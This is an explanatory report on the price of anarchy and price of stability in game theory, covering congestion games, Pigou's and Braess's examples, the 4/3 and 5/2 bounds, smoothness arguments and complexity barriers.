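# Price of anarchy and price of stability: what each measures, and when the bounds mislead

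## Games, equilibria and the two ratios

The price of anarchy and the price of stability are two ratios from game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each person's result depends on others' choices. Both measure how much a group loses when its members pursue their own interests instead of following a common plan. When drivers each take the quickest road, everyone's journey can be longer than if a traffic controller had assigned the routes. Firms that each lay the cable that suits them can together pay for more cable than they need. The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst stable outcome divided by the cost of the best possible plan, while the price of stability uses the best stable outcome instead of the worst. Computer scientists developed the two ratios between 1999 and 2004, mostly with the Internet in mind, and researchers have since applied them to road traffic, auctions,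 shop locations and prize contests.

### Players, strategies and equilibria

A game has a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that determines each player's cost from the strategies they all choose. An outcome is a choice of one strategy for each player. The social cost of an outcome is the sum of the players' costs, unless an author specifies another objective. The optimal cost is the lowest social cost of any outcome.

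A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The equilibrium is pure if nobody randomises. In a mixed equilibrium, at least one player chooses at random among several strategies, independently of the other players, and no player can lower their expected cost by switching. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no pure equilibrium, but John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

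An equilibrium can be worse for every player than another outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each choose between silence and confession. If both stay silent, each serves two years, and if both confess, each serves four. If only one confesses, the confessor serves one year and the other serves five. Confessing shortens a player's sentence by one year whatever the other does, so both confess and serve eight years in total, compared with four if both had stayed silent. This is the game's only equilibrium.

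### The ratios for a single game

For one game, with social cost as the objective, the definitions are:

price of anarchy = cost of the worst equilibrium ÷ optimal cost

price of stability = cost of the best equilibrium ÷ optimal cost

The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, which is therefore both the worst and the best, so both ratios equal 8/4, or 2. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007) calculate the same value for the same costs in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*. The ratios can differ only when a game has several equilibria with different costs.

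A small example shows how far apart the two ratios can be. Ten players need to connect the same two points and can use either of two links. One link costs 1.1 and the other costs 10, regardless of how many players use them. The players pay by fair cost sharing, which splits each link's cost equally among its users.

| Outcome | Each player pays | A player who moves alone pays | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
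| All ten on the cheap link | 0.11 | 10 | 1.1 |
| All ten on the dear link | 1 | 1.1 | 10 |

Both outcomes are equilibria. Players on the expensive link would all prefer that the whole group move, but a player who moves alone pays the full 1.1 instead of 1. No split between the links is an equilibrium, because a player on the expensive link then pays more than 1 and could switch to the cheap link for 0.55 or less. The optimum is for everyone to use the cheap link, so the price of stability is 1.1/1.1 = 1, while the price of anarchy is 10/1.1, about 9.1.

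Roughgarden's lecture notes *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2013) present this example as the 1980s contest between two video formats, Betamax and VHS. Enthusiasts thought Betamax was better, but a customer gained little from owning it if the local shop rented only VHS. Roughgarden also calls the example's bad equilibrium "manifestly unreasonable", which is an important objection when interpreting a price of anarchy of 9.1.

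Both ratios depend on which equilibria one counts. The two-link game has one mixed equilibrium, in which every player takes the cheap link with a probability of about 1.7 per cent. Either link then costs a player about 1.018 in expectation, so nobody gains by favouring one of them. Sometimes the players split between the links and the group pays for both, so the expected social cost is about 10.18, slightly more than at the worst pure equilibrium. The price of anarchy over mixed equilibria is therefore about 9.25.

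Most authors define the price of stability over pure equilibria only. Roughgarden and Tardos explain that the ratio makes most sense when somebody proposes an outcome to the players, and that a mixed equilibrium is hard to read as a single proposal because it may randomise over outcomes none of which is an equilibrium. However, *Simultaneous Contests with Equal Sharing Allocation of Prizes* (2022) defines both ratios over mixed equilibria.

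Papers also differ in which quantity they put on top of the fraction. For costs, the equilibrium goes on top, so both ratios are at least 1. When players maximise payoffs, one common convention inverts the fraction so that the ratios are still at least 1. *Diversity-seeking Jump Games in Networks* (2023), for instance, divides the best achievable total payoff by the total payoff at equilibrium. Other papers, including *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (2021) and some on auctions, leave the equilibrium on top, which gives ratios of at most 1. A price of anarchy of 1/2 in these papers is equivalent to 2 in the inverted convention. This report uses ratios of at least 1, so a larger number means a larger loss.

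### The ratios for a class of games

No bound on either ratio holds for all games. In the prisoner's dilemma, both ratios grow without limit as the sentences for mutual confession get longer, provided that confessing still saves each suspect a year. Theorists therefore look for classes of games, such as road networks with a certain kind of congestion, in which the ratios stay below a fixed number.

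The price of anarchy or price of stability of a class of games is the largest value of that ratio for any game in the class. *Hotelling-Downs with Facility Synergy* (2026), which studies businesses choosing where to locate, defines both ratios this way. If some games in the class may have no pure equilibrium, authors take the maximum over the games that have one.

For a class of games, the price of stability describes the best equilibrium of the worst game. Many authors call it the optimistic measure, but only the choice of equilibrium is optimistic, because the measure takes the worst case over games just as the price of anarchy does. *Equilibria in Quantitative Concurrent Games* (2018) shows that in concurrent games with costs, in which players move simultaneously through a set of states, the price of stability may be exponentially large and the price of anarchy infinite.

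Fair cost sharing among ten players shows the difference between a game and its class. If the cheap link costs exactly 1 instead of 1.1, a player who switches to it alone from the expensive link still pays 1, so everybody staying on the expensive link is still an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is exactly 10. No ten-player network can have a higher price of anarchy. At any equilibrium, each player could switch alone to their route in the optimal plan, and even if they had to pay for the whole route themselves, they would pay at most the cost of the entire optimal network. Since nobody gains by switching, each player already pays at most that much, and the ten together pay at most ten times the optimum.

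The price of stability of the same class is about 2.93, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, although the two-link game has a price of stability of 1. A different network with ten players, whose only equilibrium costs almost 2.93 times its optimum, sets the figure for the class. Every network in the class has some equilibrium that costs no more than 2.93 times the optimum, and it may cost much less.

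### Congestion games and Rosenthal's potential

Most of the known results about both ratios come from congestion games, the family that includes the two-link game. In a congestion game, players choose sets of resources, and the cost of each resource to a user depends only on how many players use it. On a road network, the resources are stretches of road, a strategy is a route, and the cost of a stretch is the time it takes to drive, which rises with the number of cars. The definition also covers fair cost sharing, where each user's cost for a resource falls as more players use it.

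An atomic congestion game has finitely many players, each large enough to affect congestion. In a nonatomic game each player is negligible, like one car in the traffic of a large city, so only the share of traffic on each road matters.

In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal proved that every atomic congestion game has a pure equilibrium. The proof rests on a potential function, a single function of the outcome that changes by exactly as much as the cost of any player who switches strategy. Write cₑ(x) for the cost of resource e to each user when x players use it, and nₑ for the number of players who use it in outcome s. Rosenthal's potential is

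Φ(s) = Σₑ [cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(nₑ)],

where the outer sum runs over all resources. One can picture the players of each resource arriving one after another, each paying the price that applies at the moment of arrival.

Suppose one player switches. For each resource the player leaves, the bracket loses its last term, cₑ(nₑ), which was the player's cost there. For each resource the player joins, the bracket gains a term, cₑ(nₑ + 1), which is the player's new cost there. The other brackets don't change. So Φ changes by exactly the change in the player's own cost, even though the switch may raise or lower the costs of many other players.

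Suppose players move one at a time, in any order, and each move lowers the mover's cost. Every move then also lowers Φ, so play can never return to an earlier outcome. A finite game has finitely many outcomes, so the moves must eventually stop. They can stop only at an outcome where no player has an improving move, which is a pure Nash equilibrium.

The argument proves that the process ends, but not that it ends quickly. It limits the number of moves only to the number of outcomes, which is 1,024 for ten players who each choose between two links and doubles with each additional player.

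In the two-link game, the potential Φ is about 29.3 when all ten players use the expensive link. If one player moves to the cheap link, Φ rises to about 29.4. The increase of 0.1 equals the rise in that player's cost, from 1 to 1.1. If a second player follows, that player's cost drops from 1.11 to 0.55 and Φ falls to about 28.8. Each further move to the cheap link lowers Φ, which reaches about 3.2 when all ten players are there. Both equilibria are local minima of Φ, since it rises if any one player moves away, but the minimum at the bad equilibrium is shallow.

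Rosenthal's potential function differs from social cost, so players whose moves all lower the potential may still end up far from the optimum. The gap depends on how closely the two functions agree and on which equilibrium the players reach. In atomic games with affine costs (a constant plus an amount proportional to the number of users), every pure equilibrium costs at most 5/2 times the optimum. In nonatomic games, an integral replaces the inner sum of the potential. If costs are continuous and never fall as traffic grows, this potential is convex, and Roughgarden explains that all equilibria therefore have the same total cost. The price of anarchy and the price of stability are then equal.

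### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria

Potential functions do not extend far beyond congestion games. If the players on a road network control different amounts of traffic, a pure equilibrium may not exist, even with two players. A mixed equilibrium always exists, but computing one seems intractable in general, so it is doubtful that players would find it. Theorists therefore also use two looser equilibrium concepts that allow the players' random choices to depend on one another.

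A joint distribution over outcomes is a correlated equilibrium if, when a trusted party draws an outcome from it and tells each player only their own part, no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. Roughgarden's example is a traffic light. Two drivers meet at a crossing, each would rather go than wait, and a crash is far worse than waiting. The light shows green to one driver and red to the other. The driver who sees red knows that the other has green, and so prefers to stop.

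A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over the players' strategies from which no player gains by committing to one fixed strategy before hearing any recommendation. It gives players fewer ways to deviate than a correlated equilibrium does.

Another of Roughgarden's examples is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium. Four players each choose one of six links, numbered 0 to 5, and a player's cost is the number of players on the chosen link. A coin toss selects either the even links or the odd links. The players are then assigned at random to the three selected links, two on one link and one on each of the others, so each player's expected cost is 3/2. A player who commits in advance to link 3 finds it empty half the time, for a cost of 1. The other half of the time, the player shares it with one other player on average, for an expected cost of 2.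 The overall expected cost is still 3/2, so committing gains nothing and the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player whom the trusted party sends to link 2 can infer that the odd links are empty and move to link 3 for a cost of 1.

Every pure equilibrium is a mixed equilibrium in which each player puts all the probability on one strategy. Every mixed equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated one. Moving to a wider class can only add equilibria, so it can raise the price of anarchy but never lower it. An upper bound on the price of anarchy for coarse correlated equilibria therefore holds for the other three classes too.

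### Where the two ratios came from

In *Worst-case Equilibria* (2009, the journal version of a 1999 conference paper), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou ask how much performance a system like the Internet loses when no authority controls its users and service providers. Computer scientists already had ratios for the loss an algorithm suffers when it cannot see future inputs and when its computing time is limited. The new ratio measured the loss from a lack of coordination. Earlier studies of networks had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, but Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou chose the worst because nobody in their setting was steering the players towards a good one.

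"Worst-case Equilibria", by Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, models several agents who each send traffic over one of a set of parallel links. The social cost is the expected load on the busiest link. Suppose there are two identical links and two agents, each with one unit of traffic. In the obvious equilibrium, the agents use different links, and the busiest link carries a load of 1. If both agents toss a fair coin instead, neither can do better by choosing differently, but they pick the same link half the time, so the expected load on the busiest link is 3/2. The paper proves that with two identical links, the ratio of the worst equilibrium's social cost to the lowest possible social cost never exceeds 3/2, however many agents there are. This ratio was originally called the "coordination ratio". Papadimitriou introduced the term "price of anarchy" in a 2001 paper, and the older term fell out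 of use.

Interest in the best equilibrium revived because the worst can be very bad in traffic models with road capacities. *On the performance of user equilibria in traffic networks* (Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2003) added these capacities, which limit how many cars each road can carry. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) shows that a network with capacities can have many equilibria, some of them terrible, whereas all equilibria of the nonatomic model without capacities have the same total travel time.

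In one of their networks, half the drivers use a road that takes a fixed time M because all the quicker routes are full. The total travel time at this equilibrium is (M + 1)/2, while the optimum is 3/2. The ratio between them is 100 when M is 299, and it keeps growing with M. However, the optimum of that network is also an equilibrium. They proved that, for the best equilibrium, the worst possible ratio is the same in networks with capacities as in networks without them.

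Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues called the ratio the "optimistic price of anarchy" in the 2003 conference version of *Near-Optimal Network Design with Selfish Agents*. A year later, a partly overlapping group renamed it the "price of stability" in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* (Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004). They argue that users in most networks do not interact in complete anarchy. Users deal with a protocol, a set of technical rules that in effect proposes a joint solution, which each user can accept or defect from. A designer who wants the proposal to last must choose an equilibrium, an outcome that no user wants to leave, and will naturally choose the cheapest one. The price of stability measures what the designer loses, relative to the optimum, by proposing only equilibria.

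The price of anarchy suits a system with no coordinating protocol, where the players might land in any equilibrium, and the price of stability suits one in which somebody can propose an outcome at the start. Roughgarden's examples of such proposals include default software settings and the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Mądry, Charab and Elguindy (2012), in *Lecture 7*, point out that the price of anarchy is most informative when it is low, because every equilibrium is then close to optimal, and the price of stability when it is high, because every equilibrium is then far from optimal. The two-link game has a price of anarchy of 9.1 and a price of stability of 1, so its outcome depends on whether anyone can get ten players to start on the lower-cost link.

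## The price of anarchy: what a bound on the worst equilibrium guarantees

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou described two roads from one town to another that have become the standard example of inefficient traffic. The wide road takes an hour regardless of how many cars use it. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. The game is nonatomic, with one unit of traffic in total.

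The narrow road never takes more than an hour, so at equilibrium everybody uses it and takes an hour. The social cost is 1. If a planner sends only a share x of the drivers along the narrow road, the social cost is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest when x is 1/2. Half the drivers then take an hour and the other half take half an hour, for a social cost of 3/4. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

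Drivers overcrowd the narrow road because each considers only their own travel time. A newcomer spends x hours on the road but adds 2x hours to the total travel time, since the newcomer also slows down everybody already there. The planner stops sending cars when 2x reaches one hour, but drivers keep coming until x reaches one hour.

### The 4/3 bound for affine costs

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that in nonatomic routing, if the travel time on each edge is an affine function of its traffic, the total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 times the optimum. The bound holds for any network, with any number of origins and destinations, and Pigou's two-road example reaches it.

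Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses later found a shorter proof, which Hoefer, in *Prices of Anarchy and Stability*, sets out. Write fₑ for the traffic on road e at equilibrium, gₑ for the traffic on it under some other plan, and C(f) and C(g) for the two social costs. Suppose that every road's travel time stayed frozen at its equilibrium value. All drivers are already on a fastest route at those times, so rerouting them according to the other plan could not lower the total:

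C(f) ≤ Σₑ gₑcₑ(fₑ).

In reality the travel times would change with the traffic. Replacing the frozen times with the true ones gives

C(f) ≤ C(g) + Σₑ gₑ[cₑ(fₑ) − cₑ(gₑ)].

If the road's cost is ax + b, its term in the last sum is a·g(f − g). For a given f, this is largest when g is half of f, so it is at most af²/4. That is no more than a quarter of f(af + b), the road's share of the equilibrium cost. Adding up the roads gives C(f) ≤ C(g) + C(f)/4, so C(f) ≤ (4/3)C(g). This holds for any plan g, including the optimal one.

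The theorem also limits the damage in Braess's paradox, where a new road makes everyone's journey longer. Suppose that two routes each consist of one road that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it, and one that always takes an hour. The drivers split evenly, and each takes an hour and a half. If a new link that takes no time lets drivers use both x-hour roads in succession, they all do so, and each takes two hours. The old traffic pattern is still available and still optimal, so the ratio is again 4/3. The theorem implies that with affine travel times, closing roads can't cut the total travel time at equilibrium by more than a quarter. Roughgarden and Tardos apply the same reasoning to a weight that hangs from a network of strings and ideal springs. Cutting a taut string can make the weight rise, but by no more than a quarter of its original distance from the support.

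In all these networks the price of stability equals the price of anarchy, because nonatomic equilibria minimise a convex potential. If a road's travel time differed between two equilibria, any mixture of the two would have a lower potential than either, which is impossible because both already minimise it. Every road, and therefore every driver's journey, takes equally long at both equilibria. On Pigou's roads, a planner who may only propose equilibria can do no better than a ratio of 4/3. Doing better requires changing the game, for example by adding a toll on the narrow road worth half an hour of a driver's time.

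If drivers tolerate slightly slower routes, a planner can reduce travel times below their equilibrium level. In *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, Cheng and Jiang (2026) place ten copies of Pigou's network end to end. At the exact equilibrium, everyone takes the narrow road at every stage, and each journey lasts ten hours. If a navigation app instead gives each tenth of the drivers a different stage at which to take the wide road, every narrow road carries 90 per cent of the traffic and each journey lasts 9.1 hours. A driver who ignored the app and took only narrow roads would need 9 hours, so each driver accepts a route about 1 per cent slower than the fastest and gets home 9 per cent sooner than at equilibrium. Cheng and Jiang prove that if drivers accept routes slower by a fraction ε and cost functions are polynomials of degree d, the social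 cost can rise or fall by a fraction of roughly √(dε).

### Steeper costs

The bound of 4/3 depends on the costs being affine. If the narrow road takes x^p hours instead of x, all drivers still use it at equilibrium and take an hour. At the optimum, only a share (p + 1)^(−1/p) of them use it. Roughgarden's *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* (2002) proved that no network whose costs are polynomials of degree at most p with no negative coefficients has a higher ratio than this pair of roads. That ratio is 1/[1 − p(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p)], which grows in proportion to p/ln p.

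| Degree p | Share on the narrow road at the optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 0.577 | 1.626 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 1.896 |
| 4 | 0.669 | 2.151 |
| 8 | 0.760 | 3.081 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 18.3 |

With degree p = 100, moving 4.5 per cent of drivers to the wide road would cut everyone else's journey from an hour to 36 seconds, but no driver has a reason to switch. The price of anarchy grows without limit as p increases, so no single number bounds it for all non-decreasing cost functions.

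Roughgarden's theorem also shows that making a network more complicated does not worsen the worst case in this model. For a given class of costs, the worst case occurs on parallel roads, and two roads are enough if the class includes constant costs. Drivers with different origins and destinations may cause further losses in a particular city, but they do not change the guarantee. A road authority can therefore lower the guarantee only by keeping costs from rising steeply, since restricting its network to a simpler layout has no effect on it.

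Roughgarden and Tardos found another kind of guarantee that holds even when travel times rise steeply with traffic. The total travel time at equilibrium, C(f), is never more than that of the optimal plan for twice as much traffic. To prove this, let g be any plan that carries twice the traffic between each origin and destination. If each road's travel time is held at its equilibrium value, every driver in g takes at least as long as an equilibrium driver making the same trip. Since g has twice as many drivers for each trip, Σₑ gₑcₑ(fₑ) is at least 2C(f). The same sum is also at most C(g) + C(f). If g puts at least as much traffic on a road as f does, the road is at least as slow under g, so its term is at most gₑcₑ(gₑ). If g puts less traffic on it, the term is at most fₑcₑ(fₑ). Hence 2C(f) ≤ C(g) + C(f), so C(f) ≤ C(g).

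### The 5/2 bound for finitely many players

When each player is large enough to affect congestion, the losses can be greater. In *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved that the price of anarchy for pure equilibria of atomic congestion games with affine costs is at most 5/2, and that some games reach this bound.

To prove the upper bound, let s be a pure equilibrium and s* an optimal outcome. Let zₑ and yₑ be the numbers of players who use resource e in s and s*, respectively. When x players use e, each incurs a cost of aₑx + bₑ, where aₑ and bₑ are nonnegative constants.

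Since s is an equilibrium, player i would not gain by switching alone to sᵢ*, the strategy that i uses in the optimal outcome. After the switch, i would share each resource of sᵢ* with at most zₑ others. So the player's present cost satisfies

Cᵢ(s) ≤ Σ [aₑ(zₑ + 1) + bₑ], summed over the resources e in sᵢ*.

Now add up these inequalities for all players. Resource e appears once for each of the yₑ players who use it in the optimum, which gives

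C(s) ≤ Σₑ yₑ[aₑ(zₑ + 1) + bₑ].

The right-hand side multiplies the loads of one outcome by the loads of the other. The next inequality separates them. For all non-negative integers y and z,

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

To check the claim, we multiply it by 3 and move everything to one side, which gives 5y² + z² − 3yz − 3y ≥ 0. If y = 0, the left side is z², which is never negative. If y = 1, it is (z − 1)(z − 2), which is negative only when z is strictly between 1 and 2, and z is a whole number. If y is 2 or more, the left side is lowest at z = 3y/2, where it equals y(11y/4 − 3), which is positive.

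Apply the inequality to each resource and multiply by aₑ. The constant part needs no such care, because bₑyₑ is obviously at most (5/3)bₑyₑ + (1/3)bₑzₑ. The sum of the terms with yₑ is then 5/3 of the optimal cost, and the sum of the terms with zₑ is 1/3 of the equilibrium cost:

C(s) ≤ (5/3)C(s*) + (1/3)C(s).

Subtracting C(s)/3 from both sides leaves (2/3)C(s) ≤ (5/3)C(s*), so C(s) ≤ (5/2)C(s*).

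### A three-player game that attains 5/2

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias show that the bound is exact with a game of three players and six resources, h₁, h₂, h₃, g₁, g₂ and g₃. Each resource costs every user as much as the number of users. Each player has two strategies:

| Player | Short strategy | Long strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h₁, g₁ | h₂, h₃, g₂ |
| 2 | h₂, g₂ | h₁, h₃, g₃ |
| 3 | h₃, g₃ | h₁, h₂, g₁ |

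If everyone plays the short strategy, no players share a resource. Each player has a cost of 2, and the social cost is 6. This is the optimum because every strategy uses at least two resources.

If everyone plays the long strategy, two players use each h and one player uses each g. Each player's cost is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so the social cost is 15. If player 1 switched to the short strategy, h₁ would cost 3 because players 2 and 3 already use it, and g₁ would cost 2 because player 3 already uses it. Player 1's cost would still be 5, so switching gains nothing. The same holds for the other two players by symmetry, so the outcome is an equilibrium, and its social cost is 15/6 = 5/2 times the optimum.

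The inequality used in the proof, y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z², holds with equality for every resource in this game, because each has one user in the optimum (y = 1) and either one or two at the equilibrium (z = 1 or 2). The players are also indifferent between their strategies, and *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) studies this kind of instability.

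With two players the price of anarchy is lower, at exactly 2. If all N players have the same set of strategies, it is also lower, at (5N − 2)/(2N + 1), which is about 2.29 for ten players and approaches 5/2 as N grows.

The guarantee covers the players' total cost, not any individual player's cost. In another of Christodoulou and Koutsoupias's games, player 1 must use ten particular resources. Each of 90 other players can either use ten private resources, at a total cost of 10, or join player 1 on one resource. At one equilibrium, nine players join player 1 on each resource, so ten players share each one. Each joiner's cost is 10, the same as with the private resources, but player 1's cost is 100. The total is 1,000, only a third above the lowest possible total of 750. If the social cost is instead the cost of the worst-off player, the ratio of the equilibrium cost to the lowest possible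 cost is 10, since player 1's cost could have been 10 without raising anyone else's. For games of this kind, the ratio grows in proportion to the square root of the number of players.

### Smoothness and the extension theorem

The 5/2 proof uses only a small part of the assumption that s is an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to any other strategy, but the proof uses this for only one switch per player, to their strategy in the optimal outcome. The rest of the argument holds for any outcome, because the inequality about y and z holds for any loads.

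Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, turned this observation into a general method. Write Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) for player i's cost if i alone switches from s to sᵢ*. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two outcomes s and s*,

Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

If μ is less than 1, every pure equilibrium costs at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum. As before, C(s) is at most the left-hand side at an equilibrium, and rearranging gives the bound. Tardos's informal explanation in *Networks Games 2* is that if s costs much more than s*, players moving alone can capture some of the improvement, so s can't be an equilibrium.

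The bounds so far fit this pattern. Atomic congestion games with affine costs are (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, which gives a bound of 5/2. Nonatomic ones are (1, 1/4)-smooth, which gives 4/3. Fair cost sharing among n players is (n, 0)-smooth, which gives n.

Roughgarden's extension theorem states that every bound proved in this way also holds for mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. At a coarse correlated equilibrium, player i cannot gain by committing in advance to sᵢ*, and that is the only deviation the proof needs. Taking expectations on both sides gives

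E[C(s)] ≤ Σᵢ E[Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ λC(s*) + μE[C(s)],

and the same bound of λ/(1 − μ) follows.

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias had extended their proof to mixed equilibria by working with expected loads, which need not be whole numbers. The inequality about y and z fails for some fractions, so they used a weaker version and obtained a bound of about 2.618. Roughgarden keeps the bound at 5/2 by applying the inequality to each possible outcome, where the loads are whole numbers, before averaging.

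The theorem also covers players who never reach an equilibrium but learn from experience. In no-regret learning, a player's average cost over many rounds is eventually no worse than that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight, up to an error that shrinks to zero. Each player therefore does at least about as well as by always playing sᵢ*, and adding up the rounds gives the same bound for the average social cost, again with a vanishing error. This version of the guarantee assumes much less about the players, because simple algorithms achieve no regret in any finite game, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium can be computationally intractable. However, it bounds only the average cost, and *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that with two identical links, the 5/2 bound is loose enough to allow an outcome in which everyone uses the same link.

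A similar bound holds when players only roughly optimise. If each player's cost in an affine congestion game is at most 1 + ε times what they could get by switching strategy, with ε < 2, then the social cost is at most 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε) times the optimum. For ε = 0.1, that is about 2.9.

The method also works for payoffs. Suppose that companies choose where to build facilities, and that an extra facility never reduces the total value but adds less the more facilities there already are. Suppose also that each company earns at least as much as its presence adds to the total value, and that the companies together never earn more than that total. Then every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible value, so the price of anarchy is at most 2. The extension theorem carries this bound over to learning companies.

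### Where smoothness gives a poor bound or none

For some classes of games, the best smoothness bound equals the true price of anarchy even for pure equilibria. Roughgarden proved this for congestion games with any fixed set of allowed cost functions, as long as the costs are non-negative and never fall as more players use a resource. The worst-case ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost in such a class is therefore the same for pure equilibria as for the broader set of coarse correlated equilibria.

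Other classes lack this property. When every player chooses one link from the same set of parallel links with affine costs, the pure price of anarchy is 4/3. But in the earlier game with four players and six links, each player's cost is 1 at a pure equilibrium and 3/2 at the mixed equilibrium in which everyone picks a link at random. No smoothness argument can prove a bound of 4/3 for these games, because the bound would also have to hold at the mixed equilibrium, and it doesn't.

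In a more extreme example from Hoefer, two players each choose A or B. Each has a cost of 1 if they match and 100 if they don't. Both pure equilibria are optimal, so the pure price of anarchy is 1. It is also an equilibrium for both players to choose by tossing a fair coin, which gives an expected cost 50.5 times the optimum. With μ at or above zero, the best smoothness bound is 100. The definition of smoothness compares an outcome with the results of players moving alone, and in this game a player who moves alone from one optimal outcome towards the other raises both players' costs from 1 to 100. Smoothness works well when low cost does not depend on close coordination.

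### Reading small and large ratios

A small price of anarchy is reassuring because it limits the loss at every equilibrium, so no one has to predict which one will arise. An engineer who knows only that a network's delays are affine and that each user is negligible can be sure that selfish routing adds at most a third to the optimal total travel time. If the bound comes from a smoothness argument, the engineer need not even assume that users reach an equilibrium. An increase of a third may still be unacceptable, since avoiding it on a busy road network could be worth a great deal of money.

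A large price of anarchy shows only that some game in the class has a bad equilibrium. Players may not end up there, and a typical game in the class may not have such an equilibrium. Even on one network, the ratio may change with the amount of traffic. In the three-player game, the optimum, where everyone plays the short strategy, is also an equilibrium. Each player's cost there is 2 and would rise to 6 if that player switched, so the optimum is considerably more stable than the equilibrium that produces the ratio of 5/2.

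### Lower bounds from hard optimisation problems

A designer who finds the price of anarchy too high may try to change the game, for example by adding tolls or new auction rules. Roughgarden proved in *Barriers to Near-Optimal Equilibria* that the improvement from such changes is often limited. If no efficient algorithm can approximate the optimum to within some factor, equilibria generally cannot guarantee that factor either.

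The argument for congestion games uses two classes of yes-or-no questions, NP and coNP. A question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ. Suppose it is NP-hard to tell games whose optimal cost is at most C* from games whose optimal cost is at least ρC*, and that the price of anarchy is some α smaller than ρ. In a game of the first kind, every equilibrium costs at most αC*, which is less than ρC*. In a game of the second kind, every outcome costs at least ρC*, including the equilibria. An equilibrium is therefore a short proof of which kind of game it is, for "no" answers as well as "yes" answers, and NP and coNP would be the same. So if they differ, the price of anarchy is at least ρ.

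This reasoning requires that an equilibrium always exists, that it has a short description, and that a computer can quickly check that it is an equilibrium and compute its cost. Pure equilibria of congestion games meet all of these conditions. The complexity assumption is different for other equilibrium concepts. For correlated equilibria in games of manageable size, for example, it is enough to assume that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly.

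For auctions, a version of this argument needs no unproved assumption, because it relies on how much bidders would have to tell each other. Suppose many items are for sale and no bidder values a bundle at more than the sum of its parts. Each bidder knows only their own valuations. Telling apart cases where the best allocation is worth twice as much as in others can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. A description of an approximate mixed equilibrium is short by comparison, and each bidder can check their own part of it privately. Therefore, no auction format with a sufficiently small set of possible bids can guarantee more than half of the best total value at equilibrium, in the limit of many bidders and items. Selling each item separately to the highest bidder, who pays their bid, already guarantees half, so no other simple format has a better worst case.

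These results depend on the optimisation problem and not on the details of the players' payoffs, so they are less fragile than an ordinary bad example, such as the three-player game, which may stop working after a small change to the rules. However, the barrier does not apply where equilibria may not exist. In the auction just described, every pure equilibrium is optimal, but many sets of valuations have no pure equilibrium. The barrier also does not apply where the optimum is easy to compute and the losses come from a quirk of the rules, as in some auctions for search advertising.

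For congestion games, Roughgarden's hardness result gave a lower bound well below the true price of anarchy, which for polynomial costs of degree d grows roughly as (d/ln d)^(d+1). *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (Paccagnan and Gairing, 2021) found the exact factor below which approximating the optimum is NP-hard, which is 2 for affine costs and 5 for quadratic ones. It also designed efficiently computable taxes that bring the price of anarchy down to the same factor. Players include these taxes in the costs they try to minimise, but the social cost excludes them. In the affine case, the taxes reduce the worst-case ratio from 5/2 to 2, and no other tractable intervention can reduce it further under the usual complexity assumptions.

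A stricter equilibrium concept may not avoid the barrier either. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) uses Roughgarden's method to derive lower bounds for perfect and proper equilibria, two refinements of Nash equilibrium, in congestion games with polynomial costs.

### A network game with no constant bound

Smoothness arguments do not work for games in which players build a network, because a player who changes strategy alone may disconnect the network and face an infinite cost. Researchers have had to use other methods to study the price of anarchy in these games, and they answered one long-standing question only in 2026.

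In the max-distance network creation game, each of n players buys links to other players at a price α per link. Everyone can use every link, whoever paid for it. A player's cost is what they spend on links plus their distance to the farthest player, counted in links. Earlier work had proved a constant upper bound on the price of anarchy for many values of α. For the remaining values, the best known upper bound grew with n, though more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, and nobody knew whether the price of anarchy itself grew.

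Schlegel (2026), in *The price of anarchy in the max-distance network creation game*, proved that when a link costs 1, some equilibria cost at least 2^(√log₂ n − O(log log n)) times the optimum, for infinitely many n. This matches the known upper bound up to a constant factor in the exponent. OpenAI's GPT Astra model found the results and proofs, and Schlegel verified them.

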